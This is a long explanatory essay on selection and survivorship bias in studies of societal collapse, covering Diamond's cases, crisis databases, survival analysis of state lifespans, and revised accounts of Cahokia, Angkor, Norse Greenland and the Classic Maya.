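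A writer who isn't a historian has to rely on historians, and historians disagree. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warned social scientists that this creates another kind of selection bias. Historians have written differing accounts of most subjects, and each historian has a view, often unstated, of what matters and what causes what. A researcher testing a theory will naturally find the accounts that share its assumptions more convincing. If the researcher then uses those accounts as evidence, they will almost certainly seem to support the theory, even if it is wrong.

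For example, a researcher who believes that collapses follow a long decline will probably prefer Li's account of the Western Zhou's gradual weakening to Shaughnessy's account of its fall. The researcher could quote Li accurately and still mislead readers who had never heard of Shaughnessy. The problem gets worse in large datasets. If the compilers use a single history for each society, they record a disputed account as a definite entry, and people who use the data later can't see that specialists disagree.

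Lustick thought the remedy was to study the patterns in what historians have written, instead of treating any one account as the past itself. *The Problem of History Revisited*, an essay on the political economy blog Broadstreet, turns this into practical advice. Where historians disagree, writers should set out the main interpretations and explain why they prefer one. They should rely more on professional historians and archaeologists than on social scientists, who may already have picked evidence to suit a theory, and more on recent work than on old. They should also check that a historian means the same thing by a word as they do, use specific concepts instead of loose ones, and give page numbers. The essay's author admits breaking these rules, especially early on, and still finds them hard to follow, partly because journals reward a clear story.

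A reader can check someone else's book against most of these rules in a few minutes by looking at its notes. If every claim about the Maya traces back to one earlier book whose author argued for the same conclusion, the writer has probably adopted that author's selection along with the facts.

### One empire and 210 explanations

The last filter is whether the story suits a moral. In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt published *Der Fall Roms*, which lists 210 causes that people have proposed for the fall of Rome. According to the historian Michael Kempe, Demandt drew them from more than 500 opinions dating from antiquity to modern times, because he wanted both to explain the fall and to trace how later ages had judged it.

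An English version, the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, is in alphabetical order. The first thirty entries include both absolutism and anarchy, and both asceticism and bread and circuses. They also include abolition of the gods, bureaucracy and celibacy, as well as Bolshevization, an explanation that can't predate the twentieth century. Laudator Temporis Acti (2020), a blog on classical literature, quotes Ward-Perkins's favourites from the German, including *Hyperthermia*, or overheating, from too many hot baths.

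The list counts attacks by the Germans, the Huns and mounted nomads separately, though they overlap, and an empire of that size could certainly fall for several reasons at once. So the length of the list doesn't show that historians know nothing about why Rome fell, or that all the proposals are equally good. But Rome lasted so long and left so many records that people with opposite opinions can all find something in it to support them. If a writer could find a Roman parallel whether or not the lesson were true, the likelihood ratio described in the previous section is close to 1, and finding the parallel should hardly change anyone's mind.

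To see whether a moral has shaped a case, a reader can try to draw the opposite moral from it. If a columnist blames Rome's fall on high taxes, for example, the reader can check whether the same sources for the same century would also support blaming a state too poor to pay its soldiers. If they would, the evidence for the lesson has to come from somewhere other than the comparison with Rome. The reader can also find out when an explanation first became popular and what people feared then. An explanation that fits the fears of its time may still be correct, but its popularity is weak evidence for it.

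### Diamond's choice of cases

The collapses that Diamond covers in *Collapse* are now probably the best-known set of historical warnings. Kemp lists five: Pitcairn and Henderson Islands in the Pacific, Rapa Nui, the Anasazi (ancestors of the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest), the Lowland Maya and the Greenland Norse. He objects that four were small, isolated communities and three were on islands. The Maya lived in larger city-states, but in a tropical environment with fragile topsoil. Kemp finds such cases helpful individually but not the most instructive for a world connected by trade. He thinks the empires and kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean in about 1200 BC are more relevant, because they had close political and commercial ties and collapsed together.

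Diamond anticipates this objection in his prologue, where he concedes that most of the past societies he discusses in detail were small and out of the way. He says he chose them partly because events moved faster in small societies and reached more extreme outcomes, which makes them clearer illustrations. He adds that large, well-connected societies have collapsed too, such as the Maya, who numbered in the millions and traded with advanced neighbours. He also devotes a chapter to societies that succeeded (Tikopia, the New Guinea highlands and Tokugawa Japan) and compares Iceland with Norse Greenland.

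This is a good defence of the book as a study of mechanisms. Geneticists study fruit flies for a similar reason, because the generations are short and the effects are easy to see. But the results carry over only if large societies work in the same way, and isolation makes that doubtful. Diamond counts the support of friendly trading partners among the main influences on whether a society survives. An island without any can't import food after a bad harvest, but a crisis also can't spread to it from its neighbours, as may have happened among the Bronze Age kingdoms. So a set of isolated societies could make the modern world look either more or less fragile than it is.

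The successes in Diamond's book help because readers can compare them with the failures. Medical researchers often make the same kind of comparison between people who have a disease and people who don't. If they choose fairly within each group, they can learn whether smoking, for example, is more common among the sick. But this comparison doesn't show how common the disease is, because the researchers decided how many sick people to include. Diamond likewise decided how many failures and successes to include, and he chose both for being instructive, so readers can't use his book to estimate how often societies fail.

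## Finding the societies that faced the same pressure and survived

To find out how often a pressure ends in collapse, a researcher has to start from the pressure and accept whatever outcomes turn up, rather than choosing successes and failures as Diamond did. The researcher defines the pressure, lists every society exposed to it, decides what will count as collapse, and only then counts the outcomes. The counting is easy, but the three earlier steps offer nearly all the opportunities to bias the result.

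### Building a comparison set

A researcher studying drought, for example, needs a definition that someone could apply without knowing what happened next, such as ten years in a row with rainfall a fifth below the long-term average. Defining it as "a drought severe enough to cause famine" would leave out every society whose stored grain prevented famine, so the definition would depend partly on the outcome. Collapse will probably look common if only the few worst droughts qualify and rare if every dry decade does. Either threshold can be reasonable, provided the researcher chooses it before seeing the results and also reports the results under other thresholds.

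A list of societies exposed to a drought should come from a map of the drought, not from books about collapse. *Navigating polycrisis*, which describes a database of past crises, argues that nobody can judge the force of a climate shock without examining all, or at least many, of the societies it reached. The paper names survivors alongside several famous victims. The Phoenicians and New Kingdom Egypt survived the change in climate that may have helped bring down their Bronze Age neighbours. Several Mesoamerican cities thrived during the drought that many writers blame for the Maya collapse. The Ashikaga shogunate in medieval Japan, whose territory and population were comparable to those of the Classic Maya states, also survived a serious drought.

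A researcher can skew this list by choosing what counts as one society. The drought that hit the Classic Maya produced one collapse if they are counted as a single society, but dozens if each city is counted separately, which makes collapse look like the usual result of drought. The collapses of these cities are not independent evidence, because the cities traded with and fought one another, and the fall of one may have helped bring down the next.

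Researchers need to define survival and set a time limit before they look at the outcomes, because otherwise they can pick a limit that gives the answer they want. *Navigating polycrisis* suggests that repeated droughts may have weakened some of the states that survived them, and mentions Japan's later break-up into warring domains. The shogunate might count as a survivor if the limit is twenty years, but as a collapse if it is a century.

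The Near East in the sixth and seventh centuries shows how much depends on the measure. A cold period called the Late Antique Little Ice Age began there in the sixth century. Degroot and his team used the lands of the eastern Roman Empire and its Persian rival, the Sasanian Empire, as one of their cases of adaptation, because rural settlements there expanded during the cold. *Navigating polycrisis* lists the Sasanian Empire's collapse and its conquest by Muslim armies among the severe crises of the same period. Both descriptions can be true, because a researcher who counted villages and stopped in 600 would record a success. One who counted states and stopped in 660 would record a Persian failure and a Roman survival, even though the Romans had by then lost Syria and many of those villages.

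Finally, the researcher has to decide how to count societies whose fate is unknown. In a hypothetical set of 40 societies that faced a drought, 6 collapsed, 24 survived and 10 left too little evidence to tell. Leaving out the unknown cases gives a collapse rate of 6 in 30, or 20%. But the true rate could be anywhere from 15%, if all ten survived, to 40%, if all ten collapsed, so the researcher should report that range.

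### Tikopia and Tokugawa Japan

Two societies that Diamond counts as successes are useful for trying out these choices. People have lived for about 3,000 years on Tikopia, a Pacific island of less than five square kilometres. In Diamond's account, the islanders gradually replaced most of the wild forest with orchards, growing yams and other crops beneath nut and coconut trees. In about 1600 they killed all their pigs, which were damaging the gardens and eating food that people could have eaten. They also kept their numbers at roughly 1,200 through contraception, abortion, infanticide and celibacy, and some young men set out on sea voyages that they were unlikely to survive.

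Japan's problem was timber. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, ended a long period of civil war, and the peace brought a building boom that stripped much of the country's forest. A fire in 1657 destroyed much of Edo, the shoguns' capital, and rebuilding it used more wood. From the 1660s the government began to control logging closely. Officials inventoried trees, posted guards on roads and rivers, and set rules about who could use which timber. The Japanese later learned to grow trees as a crop. Diamond concludes that a society can manage its land successfully either largely by agreement within a small community, as on Tikopia, or by orders from above, as in Japan.

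These cases disprove the claim that clearing a forest always leads to collapse, but they are harder to place in a comparison set. The Tikopians replaced most of their original forest with other trees. Tikopia therefore counts as a survivor if the pressure is defined as loss of native forest, but not if it is defined as loss of tree cover. Tikopia never faced that second pressure, so its survival is not evidence about islands that did.

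It is also unclear how much Japan's forest policies contributed to its survival. Diamond points out that Japan has plenty of rain and fertile young soils, so trees grow back quickly. He adds that the Japanese spared some of their own resources by using up other people's, especially those of the Ainu, the native people of Hokkaido. Famines in the 1780s and 1830s still killed hundreds of thousands of people. To learn whether forest laws protect a society, a researcher would also need to find the societies that passed such laws and collapsed anyway. Like Cicero's sailors who prayed and drowned, those societies are left out of a chapter on successes.

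### How survivors can be cherry-picked

It is as easy to assemble a misleading collection of survivors as a misleading collection of collapses. Degroot's collection began as a search for resilience. He has openly acknowledged that when his team checked its own case studies as strictly as it had checked other people's, many of them, including his, had the faults the team was criticising. The contributors revised their cases and published tables showing how they had checked each one, which few people who collect encouraging examples do.

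The easiest way for a researcher to find a society that survived is to change the scale of the study. In *Understanding Resilience in the History of Climate Change*, Degroot mentions critics who say that the idea of resilience can favour very large scales, at which severe disruption is rare. The Ottoman Empire is an example. In the 1590s it had the worst drought in its history, along with famine, rebellion and disease. *Navigating polycrisis* describes the empire as surviving these crises and remaining a large and stable state, but also quotes an estimate that parts of it, especially in Anatolia, lost half their population or more between the 1580s and the 1630s. A researcher who measured population in Anatolia alone might well call that a collapse.

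A study of a very small area can also miss a disaster. In *Bucking the trend*, Plunkett and Swindles (2022) studied pollen and other remains in a peat bog at Slieveanorra, about 300 metres up in the hills of north-east Ireland, where farming has always been difficult. They used volcanic ash from eruptions of known date to find the levels that matched the Black Death of 1348–9 and the Great Famine of 1845–52. Neither event had any lasting effect on how people used the land there.

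This is good evidence against the assumption that communities on poor land always collapse first. But this community had only 30 to 40 members around 1900, and we can learn little from its history about how Ireland fared in the Great Famine. Plunkett and Swindles also acknowledge that, because a centimetre of peat took about 18 years to form on average, they could not tell whether the community escaped these disasters or lost many people and recovered within a generation.

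### A database of crises

Large comparisons reduce the temptation to pick convenient cases, because the compilers have to apply the same rules to every case. *Navigating polycrisis*, by the historian Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, presents one of the broadest. The team collected more than 150 crises from many regions and periods, and scored each by how many of 13 bad outcomes occurred, including uprisings, civil war, mass death, the assassination of rulers and collapse. The 169 cases they plotted ranged from almost none of these outcomes to many.

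Hoyer's team found no simple link between the environment and the severity of a crisis. Some societies fell in bad climates, but Tang China and Romanov Russia fell without any obvious environmental shock. The team thinks the condition of a society matters more, and looks for three pressures in particular: falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and a state running out of money.

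Their best example compares two periods of Qing China. In the first half of the dynasty, which began in 1644, the country had serious droughts and famines without much turmoil, and the state used its granaries to get food to people who needed it. In the nineteenth century, similar shocks came with a sharp rise in violence, including the Taiping rebellion, often described as the bloodiest civil war in history. By then each farmer had less land, corrupt officials had let the granaries decay, and the examination system had left many educated men without the posts they wanted. Differences in geography cannot explain the result, because the comparison stays within China, but other things had changed as well, including competition from Britain.

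The database can't show how often a drought leads to a crisis, because it includes only crises. If a government handled a drought so well that nobody later wrote about it, the drought is probably missing. The scores also depend on which records survive. A few cases have no bad outcomes, and Hoyer's team notes that this may mean only that the surviving sources don't record any. If each outcome adds one point, a well-documented crisis will tend to look worse than a poorly documented one that was just as bad.

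The explanation has a weakness too. The paper cites the state's suppression of the rebellions in Anatolia as evidence that Ottoman society was still fairly united and its government still capable. But surviving rebellions is part of the outcome that unity is supposed to explain. If researchers judge unity by survival, united societies will always survive. A fair test would measure unity beforehand, using other evidence such as tax receipts or granary stocks.

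### Population downturns over 30,000 years

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates instead of written records. The dates came from 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, and covered 30,000 years. Larger populations generally leave more charcoal, bones and rubbish, so the number of dated remains from each period gives a rough index of a region's population. The team fitted a curve of steady growth to each region's index and found 154 downturns, or periods when the index fell clearly below the curve.

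The median downturn lasted 98 years, and in about a third of them the index fell by more than half. The team measured how far each population fell ("resistance") and how far it had recovered by the end of the downturn ("resilience"). Populations with more frequent downturns did better on both measures. Farmers and herders had more downturns than other groups. Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure made them tougher, perhaps because survivors passed on what they had learned.

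How far to believe this depends partly on the formulas. If *b* is the index at the start of a downturn, *x* its lowest point and *e* its level at the end, then

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

A population that falls from 100 to 60 scores 1 if it climbs back to 100 and 0 if it stays at 60. It scores 0.6 if it climbs to either 90 or 110, but about −0.1 if it reaches 150, which is lower than the score for not recovering at all. Three regions, the Central China Plains, the Caribbean and the Korean Peninsula, had unusually low resilience scores, and the paper explains that many of their downturns scored below zero because the population ended up higher than it began.

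The measure of frequency is a bigger worry. For each downturn, the team divided its position in the region's sequence by the number of years it lasted, then multiplied by 1,000. A region's fifth downturn scores 100 if it lasted 50 years and only 10 if it lasted 500. The formula makes short downturns look more frequent, and short downturns also have less time to become deep. Some of the link between frequency and resistance may therefore come from the arithmetic rather than from anything people learned.

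Selection could produce the same pattern. Riris and colleagues left out studies that reported no downturns, so their sample cannot show how common downturns are. A population that dies out in its first downturn cannot go through later ones, so the populations with many downturns are those that were tough enough to last, whether or not the downturns made them tougher. Similarly, people who have finished ten marathons might cope well with an eleventh. Running may have made them fit, but the people it did not suit would have given up after the first.

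It is also hard to tell from radiocarbon dates whether people died or moved away. The team linked 20 of the downturns to changes in how people moved around, and had no clear cause for another 65. The index would fall if people left a region or began to live in a way that left fewer remains, even if no one died early. Monte Albán, a fairly well-studied hilltop city in southern Mexico, lost many of its people in the ninth century, and some scholars blame drought and war. But other settlements in the area grew as the city shrank, including some in the driest parts of the valley. Hoyer's team takes this as a sign that most people moved, probably to get away from growing inequality. Someone who dated remains only from the hilltop would have seen a population crash.

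### How a state's risk of ending changes with age

Another approach is to study how a state's risk of ending changes with its age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) uses survival analysis, which doctors use to study the risk of death and engineers use to study the failure of machines. The method measures what share of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. Scheffer's team found that the risk rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. In humans, by comparison, the risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

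They used two datasets. The larger, from Kemp's Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset, contained 324 states from before 1800. The other contained 291 and came from Seshat, a databank of world history. Both gave a similar pattern, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Kemp took some of his entries from Seshat. An earlier study by Arbesman of 42 ancient empires had found that an empire's age had no effect on its risk of ending, which was the same at 20 years as at 200.

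News reports simplified the result. *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), an article in the university magazine Resource, quotes Scheffer on a risk that increases until a state is about 200 years old, which is different from the average lifespan in its title. Kemp's average is 326 years for states of all sizes but only 155 for the largest empires, those that covered more than a million square kilometres. Lifespans range from four years for China's Later Han, in the tenth century, to more than a thousand for the Byzantine Empire.

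Kemp counts 205 states in the world today, and nobody knows how long they will last. Resilience's blog post *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) claims that researchers need to know that a society has ended before they can measure how long it lasted. That is true of a simple average but not of survival analysis, which can use unfinished lifespans.

Suppose that three of five states ended, at the ages of 100, 200 and 300, and the other two still exist, at 150 and 400. The three that ended lasted 200 years on average, but leaving out the survivors makes states look more fragile than they are. Treating the survivors as if they ended today raises the average to 230, which is still too low. Survival analysis instead counts each state only up to the last age at which it was observed. The state that has reached 150 counts toward the estimated risk of ending at age 100 but not at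 age 200, because nobody knows whether it will last that long.

| Age | States that had reached it | Ended at that age | Share that carried on | Estimated chance of lasting beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 300 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 27% |

The last column comes from multiplying the shares together (4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 is about 27%). If the researcher had used only the three states that ended, the estimated chance of lasting beyond 300 years would have been zero, even though one of the five has already lasted that long. The error is worst for recent states. If a study includes states founded in 1700 only if they had ended by 1800, it will find that all of them lasted 100 years or less.

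Even with perfect dates, the levelling off after two centuries is hard to interpret. Suppose there are 100 fragile states, each with a 50% chance of ending in any century, and 100 sturdy ones, each with a 10% chance. In the first century, 60 of the 200 end, or 30%. Of the 140 that remain, 34 end in the second century, or 24%. The group's risk falls because the fragile states tend to end sooner, although no state has become any safer. Individual states might therefore keep weakening as they age while the group's risk stays level.

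This sorting cannot explain why the risk rises at first, so the rise is the more interesting part of the result, but missing states might explain some of it. A kingdom that lasted ten years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia of empires than one that lasted three hundred. If many short-lived states are missing, young states will look safer than they were. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes a rule that could have this effect. To count as a state, a polity had to have institutions that could work without its ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died would fail that test, even though the analysis needs to include such early endings.

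Missing states may also exaggerate the difference between Kemp's two averages. An empire that conquers a million square kilometres is recorded even if it lasts only twenty years, while a small kingdom that lasts twenty years may leave no record. The average for small states would then be too high, making giant empires look more fragile by comparison than they were.

### What counts as the end of a state

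Kemp's dates follow historians' usual conventions, which group very different events together. A state in his dataset can end because its government, economy and society all broke down, or because one Chinese dynasty replaced another after a coup. He mentions Rome's change from a republic to an empire as the kind of political change that may count as an ending, although Rome reached the height of its power afterwards. The lifespan of 326 years is therefore the average time between major political breaks, and is a poor measure of how long a people or a culture lasts.

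Kemp also prepared a version with a stricter rule, under which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre where he worked on the data. Strict rules also cause disagreements, as the Byzantine Empire shows. Crusaders captured Constantinople in 1204, the Byzantines took it back in 1261, and the Ottomans conquered it for good in 1453. A historian could count one empire that ended in 1453 or two empires separated by 57 years. The second choice shortens the first empire's life by about 250 years and adds a short-lived state to the list.

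The dataset also leaves out the places that people cite most often as warnings. Kemp removed 30 polities, including the Maya, Rapa Nui, the Indus Valley civilisation and Minoan Crete, because they might not have been states or because their dates were too uncertain. He had good reasons, but anyone who compares the Maya or Rapa Nui with the average lifespan of a state is using an average that excludes them.

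Kemp's statement that most states did not end in societal collapse is plausible, but these data cannot show the percentage. In 2024 he wrote that the dataset did not yet separate real collapses from changes of rulers, and that separating them would make it far more useful. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of Old World states in which 30% collapsed because of internal pressures and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The 30% depends on the model's assumptions and is not a historical count, but the simulation illustrates how every state could end while most avoided collapse.

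The average state lifespan of 326 years is a poor substitute for a base rate of collapse, partly because it measures how long states last instead of their exposure to any particular pressure. The average doesn't mean that a state that has lasted 300 years is due to collapse in another 26, and Scheffer's result suggests that its risk is about the same as it was a century earlier.

### Peoples who left no trace, and extinctions nobody could record

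Every comparison so far depends on surviving evidence. Kemp's dataset begins in 3100 BC, so it covers about 5,000 of the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed, and it leaves out city-states and peoples without a state. When a people disappeared entirely, we may know of them only through neighbours who traded with them or tools that archaeologists find. Pitcairn and Henderson Islands were empty when Europeans arrived, and we know that Polynesians had lived there because they left durable remains. A group that lived in wooden huts on a coast now under water could have vanished without being counted as either a collapse or a survival.

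More digging can reduce this problem, but not when the disaster would have killed everyone. Historians can describe the end of the Norse settlements in Greenland because other people were still alive to notice. A disaster that killed all humans would have left no historians, so historians will always find that humanity survived, however dangerous its past was.

If 1,000 planets each had one civilisation, and each civilisation faced a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, about 980 would survive twenty centuries. At a 10% risk, about 122 would. In both cases, the surviving historians would find twenty centuries without an extinction in their own records, so they could not tell from those records which risk they had faced.

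A civilisation is about eight times as likely to survive in the safe world, so the historians' own survival may be evidence that their world is safe. It would be evidence for an outsider who picked a planet before the twenty centuries began and then checked whether anyone was left. Philosophers disagree about whether the historians should reason the same way, because the historians could not have found themselves on a dead planet.

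Ordinary collapses leave neighbours and descendants to record them, so this limit does not affect a count of droughts and fallen kingdoms, though the count can still be wrong for the other reasons above. The limit applies only to dangers that would have left nobody to count. To study those, researchers need evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as the Moon's craters, which give an estimate of how often large asteroids strike.

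## Checking the popular story against specialist work

A comparison of collapses is only as accurate as its account of each one, and the popular account of a famous collapse may be decades behind specialist research. A reader can check an account by asking five questions, which require different kinds of evidence and are prone to different mistakes.

| Question | Evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
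| What ended? | Inscriptions, palaces, written records | Taking the end of a government for the end of a people |
| How fast? | Radiocarbon dates, tree rings, layers of sediment | Squeezing centuries into a moment, or mistaking imprecise dates for a slow decline |
| How many people did the society lose? | Burials, counts of houses | Counting every empty house as a death |
| What caused it? | Pollen, sediment and climate records, with dates in the right order | Treating a plausible cause as one that somebody has tested |
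| What continued? | Villages, neighbouring towns, descendants | Treating survival as proof that people lost little |

Palaces and inscriptions are mostly evidence about rulers, so when they stop appearing, the safest conclusion is that a government ended. Middleton argues that only political units collapse, and that the cultural tradition around them often carries on. The Mycenaean people survived the end of the palace societies of Late Bronze Age Greece, although the rulers' beliefs and luxury goods disappeared with the palaces.

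Distance in time makes change look quicker than it was. Haldon, Chase and colleagues, in *Demystifying Collapse*, point out that the Ottoman and Spanish empires lost their power over two or three centuries. Historians have good records of this decline and rarely call it a collapse, but an equally long process in prehistory may be summed up in a single dramatic sentence. Poor dating can cause the opposite error. If archaeologists can date a city's last houses only to within a century, its abandonment may look gradual even if everyone left in one summer.

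Counting people is harder still, partly because longer periods leave more houses to find. Suppose a survey finds 100 houses from a period of 200 years and 50 from the following 100 years. If each house stood for 50 years, about 25 were in use at any one time in both periods, even though the total found halved. Middleton suggests two reasons why people still expect collapses to involve mass death. Biologists use "collapse" for sudden crashes in animal populations, and European colonisation killed or drove out much of the population of the Americas, Australia and the Pacific, which has influenced how people imagine earlier disasters.

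### Cahokia and the floods that came later

In 1993 Neal Lopinot and William Woods suggested that the people of Cahokia had cut down the forests on the hills east of their city, and that the bare slopes then eroded and made the local creeks flood more often and less predictably. Lopinot and Woods had good evidence for the felling, very little for the erosion and none for the floods, and they said they lacked the data to call this a probable explanation. For more than twenty years, other writers went on citing it as a possible cause of the collapse. According to National Geographic, the idea fitted the known facts and made sense, so archaeologists largely embraced it but did little to test it.

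In *Evaluating narratives of ecocide with the stratigraphic record at Cahokia Mounds*, Rankin, Barrier and Horsley (2021) tested whether floods had grown worse as the city declined. They dug at two mounds in the lowest part of the city centre and drilled 43 cores around them. Worsening floods should have buried the ground the city's people walked on under layers of mud. At one mound, the top ten centimetres of that ground contained clinker and slag, which are waste from burning coal, so it had stayed at the surface until miners reached the area in the middle of the nineteenth century. The half-metre of flood mud above it contained coal waste all the way through. The creeks therefore started to flood badly more than 400 years after the last Cahokians had left.

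Under the other mound, the team found mud from a much earlier flood, around the time the city was growing. The inhabitants responded to that flood by building the mound on top of the mud. Rankin and colleagues also cite a pollen study in which trees became scarcer before Cahokia grew large and then held steady while people lived there, so earlier estimates of how much wood the inhabitants used may be too high.

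The excavations covered a small area, though an earlier survey had found the same buried soil in other parts of the floodplain. Their findings also apply only to the creeks. Floods on the Mississippi depend on weather far upstream, and another team has found signs of a large Mississippi flood in about 1200. The study rules out one explanation, or at least makes it very unlikely, but doesn't offer a new one. The archaeologist T. R. Kidder, in *Scant evidence that 'wood overuse' at Cahokia caused local flooding, subsequent collapse* (2021), considers that useful in itself, because it pushes researchers to look for other explanations.

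*Severe Little Ice Age drought in the midcontinental United States* links Cahokia's final abandonment, between 1350 and 1400, to a long drought that may have been the worst there in 1,600 years. But the population had begun to fall by about 1200, when the climate was only starting to dry, so that drought cannot have caused the initial decline. *Age and origin of a Cahokian wooden monument at the Mitchell site*, published in 2025, still describes the rate and nature of the decline as uncertain and lists political division among the possible causes. Nobody knows how many Cahokians died and how many moved away.

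### Angkor before the sack

Angkor was the capital of the Khmer kingdom, in what is now Cambodia. It covered nearly 1,000 square kilometres and may have housed more than 750,000 people, according to *The Environmental Impact of Cambodia's Ancient City of Mahendraparvata (Phnom Kulen)*. In the traditional story, an army from the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya captured the city in 1431 and completed its fall. The historian Lawrence Briggs described a sudden mass departure and called the fall "definitive, complete, and irremediable".

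Penny, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline*, studied mud from the moat of Angkor Thom, the walled citadel at the centre of the city. People who live and work beside a moat clear plants, light fires and stir up dust, so the pollen, charcoal and mineral grains in the mud give a rough measure of how heavily they used the land nearby. All of these signs declined from about 1316, more than a century before the Thai occupation. By the end of the fourteenth century, swamp plants had spread over the moat, and it seems nobody was clearing them.

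This could reverse part of the usual explanation. Other researchers have argued that droughts and floods wrecked Angkor's network of canals and reservoirs, and that the elite then left. Penny and colleagues think it more likely that the elite left first, and that the network failed because nobody was left to repair it.

The researchers had to rule out the possibility that plants floating on the moat had trapped the dust before it could sink, making a busy district look quiet. But the swamp plants spread about half a century after land use began to fall. The layers richest in plant matter also did not have consistently less mineral dust, as they should have if the plants were trapping it.

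The date of 1316 is less exact than it looks. It comes from a model based on nine radiocarbon samples, three of which were out of order and had almost no influence on the result. The oldest mud from the new moat could date from any time between 1051 and 1264. Still, the Thai army could have started the decline only if the estimate is more than a century too early. The last known inscription recording the consecration of a monument at Angkor dates from 1295, which gives the estimate some independent support.

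A greater weakness is that the results come from a single core, 70 centimetres long, taken near one gate of an enormous city. The core cannot show whether the people who left were courtiers or servants. Rice farmers in the countryside may have lived much as before, and other evidence shows that people were living and building at Angkor into the sixteenth century. Angkor did stop being the capital as the court moved closer to the rivers and the sea trade, but the decline was too slow to be a collapse under Tainter's definition.

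### The missing Greenlanders

Diamond's account of the Norse in Greenland is full of memorable details. As MIT Technology Review retells it, the colonists kept dwarf cows that were so weak by spring that people had to carry them out to the new grass. The Norse cut down their trees, the soil eroded, the hay harvest shrank and the winters grew longer. One year the trading ships did not come, and after about 500 years the colony vanished. Diamond lists starvation and violence among the fates of its people.

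At its peak, the Norse colony had about 5,000 people in two settlements 300 miles apart. Nobody disputes that eventually no Norse remained in either. Diamond insisted that they had died out, but Joel Berglund thinks they emigrated. Berglund wrote about the Norse in *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a book in which specialists respond to Diamond's cases.

McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010), in *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse*, replied that the anthropologist Niels Lynnerup had found no evidence of starvation in his study of the Greenland Norse. Berglund had telephoned Lynnerup, who said he had no idea what Diamond was referring to.

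This is a good reason to stop saying the Norse are known to have starved, but it does not prove they emigrated. People who starve quickly can die before hunger leaves a mark on their bones, and the last family on a farm may have had nobody to bury them.

A colony can also disappear gradually, without a catastrophe. Suppose a population of 5,000 shrank by 2% a year (an invented rate). It would lose 100 people in the first year, or a few boatloads of emigrants, and fewer each year after that. After 150 years, about 240 would be left. To tell a famine from a slow departure, a researcher would need to know how many people lived there in each of the last few generations, which is much harder to establish than the colony's disappearance.

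### The Classic Maya, where much of the story holds up

In the popular version, drought and overuse of the land destroyed the Maya cities, and the Maya vanished. They didn't vanish, since millions of Maya are alive today, but much of the rest is defensible. Between about 800 and 1000, large cities across the southern lowlands went through political upheaval and lost many of their people, and by 998 the Maya had stopped carving dated monuments. The same two centuries were unusually dry.

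*Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best dates for the droughts. It is based on a stalagmite from a cave near several large Maya sites. The stalagmite grew about a millimetre a year in visible layers, and the chemistry of each layer reflects that year's rain. The team took about twelve samples from each layer, so they could pick out the wet season, when the maize grows. They found eight droughts of three years or more between 871 and 1021. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, compared with ten years for the longest drought in local written records from 1500 to 1900.

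A drought that long could have killed people. According to research that James and colleagues cite, several years without normal rain would have cut the number of edible plant species available by 89%, and maize, beans and squash would all have failed. Under Spanish rule, famines after droughts are thought to have killed 20% to 50% of the Maya population in the region.

It is harder to show that particular droughts brought down particular cities. In the Puuc hills, where people depended on stored rainwater, the last dated monuments come from the early 900s, in the middle of three droughts between 893 and 916. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the whole sequence could be six years too early or too late, and well over half the years in that period were dry, so almost any date would fall in or near a drought. The end of the monuments also probably marks the end of a political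 system, because the team thinks careful water storage allowed the Puuc communities themselves to survive.

The stalagmite record cannot establish what happened in the south either, because it comes from the far north-west and is reliable only from 871, decades after the southern troubles started. Some northern cities were rising while the southern ones emptied, even though the north was already drier. The northern cities of Chichén Itzá and Uxmal later declined at different times relative to the droughts. Drought probably made things much worse, but the damage it did seems to have depended on politics and on where people lived.

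In *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize*, Sánchez-Morales, Beach and colleagues (2026) describe their excavation of a settlement beside a large system of canals and raised fields, where waterlogged ground had preserved the buildings' wooden posts. People used the site until the fourteenth century, centuries after they had abandoned most of the hills less than a kilometre away. The fields lay close to the water table, so they would have stayed wet in a drought.

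Diets in south-eastern Petén, Guatemala, show the same pattern of local differences. Maize leaves a chemical signature in human bone, and *Profiling the diets of Classic Maya communities living in Southeastern Petén*, a 2026 study, found that people there kept eating maize through the Terminal Classic, while many other communities turned to a wider range of foods. They may have eaten more of it, although the increase was not statistically significant. The sample has a survivorship bias, because the bones can only come from places where people remained to bury the dead.

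So a writer can fairly say that many southern Maya cities lost their governments and much of their population during a period of severe droughts. It would be wrong to say that drought alone caused these losses or that they happened everywhere. The survival of one wetland village also does not offset the loss of several cities.

### How an old version stays in circulation

*Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* (Peñuelas and Nogué, 2023) lists the Maya, the Roman Empire, the Norse and Easter Island together. The paper is mainly about future climate change and gives these cases only a few lines, but the references behind them are worth following up.

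They write that the Maya reached their peak in about 800–1000 and then collapsed. They blame political change and the unsustainable use of the land, "especially by deforestation and erosion", and cite a 2012 paper by Kennett and colleagues that is mainly about rainfall. James and colleagues, however, date the upheaval itself to about 800–1000.

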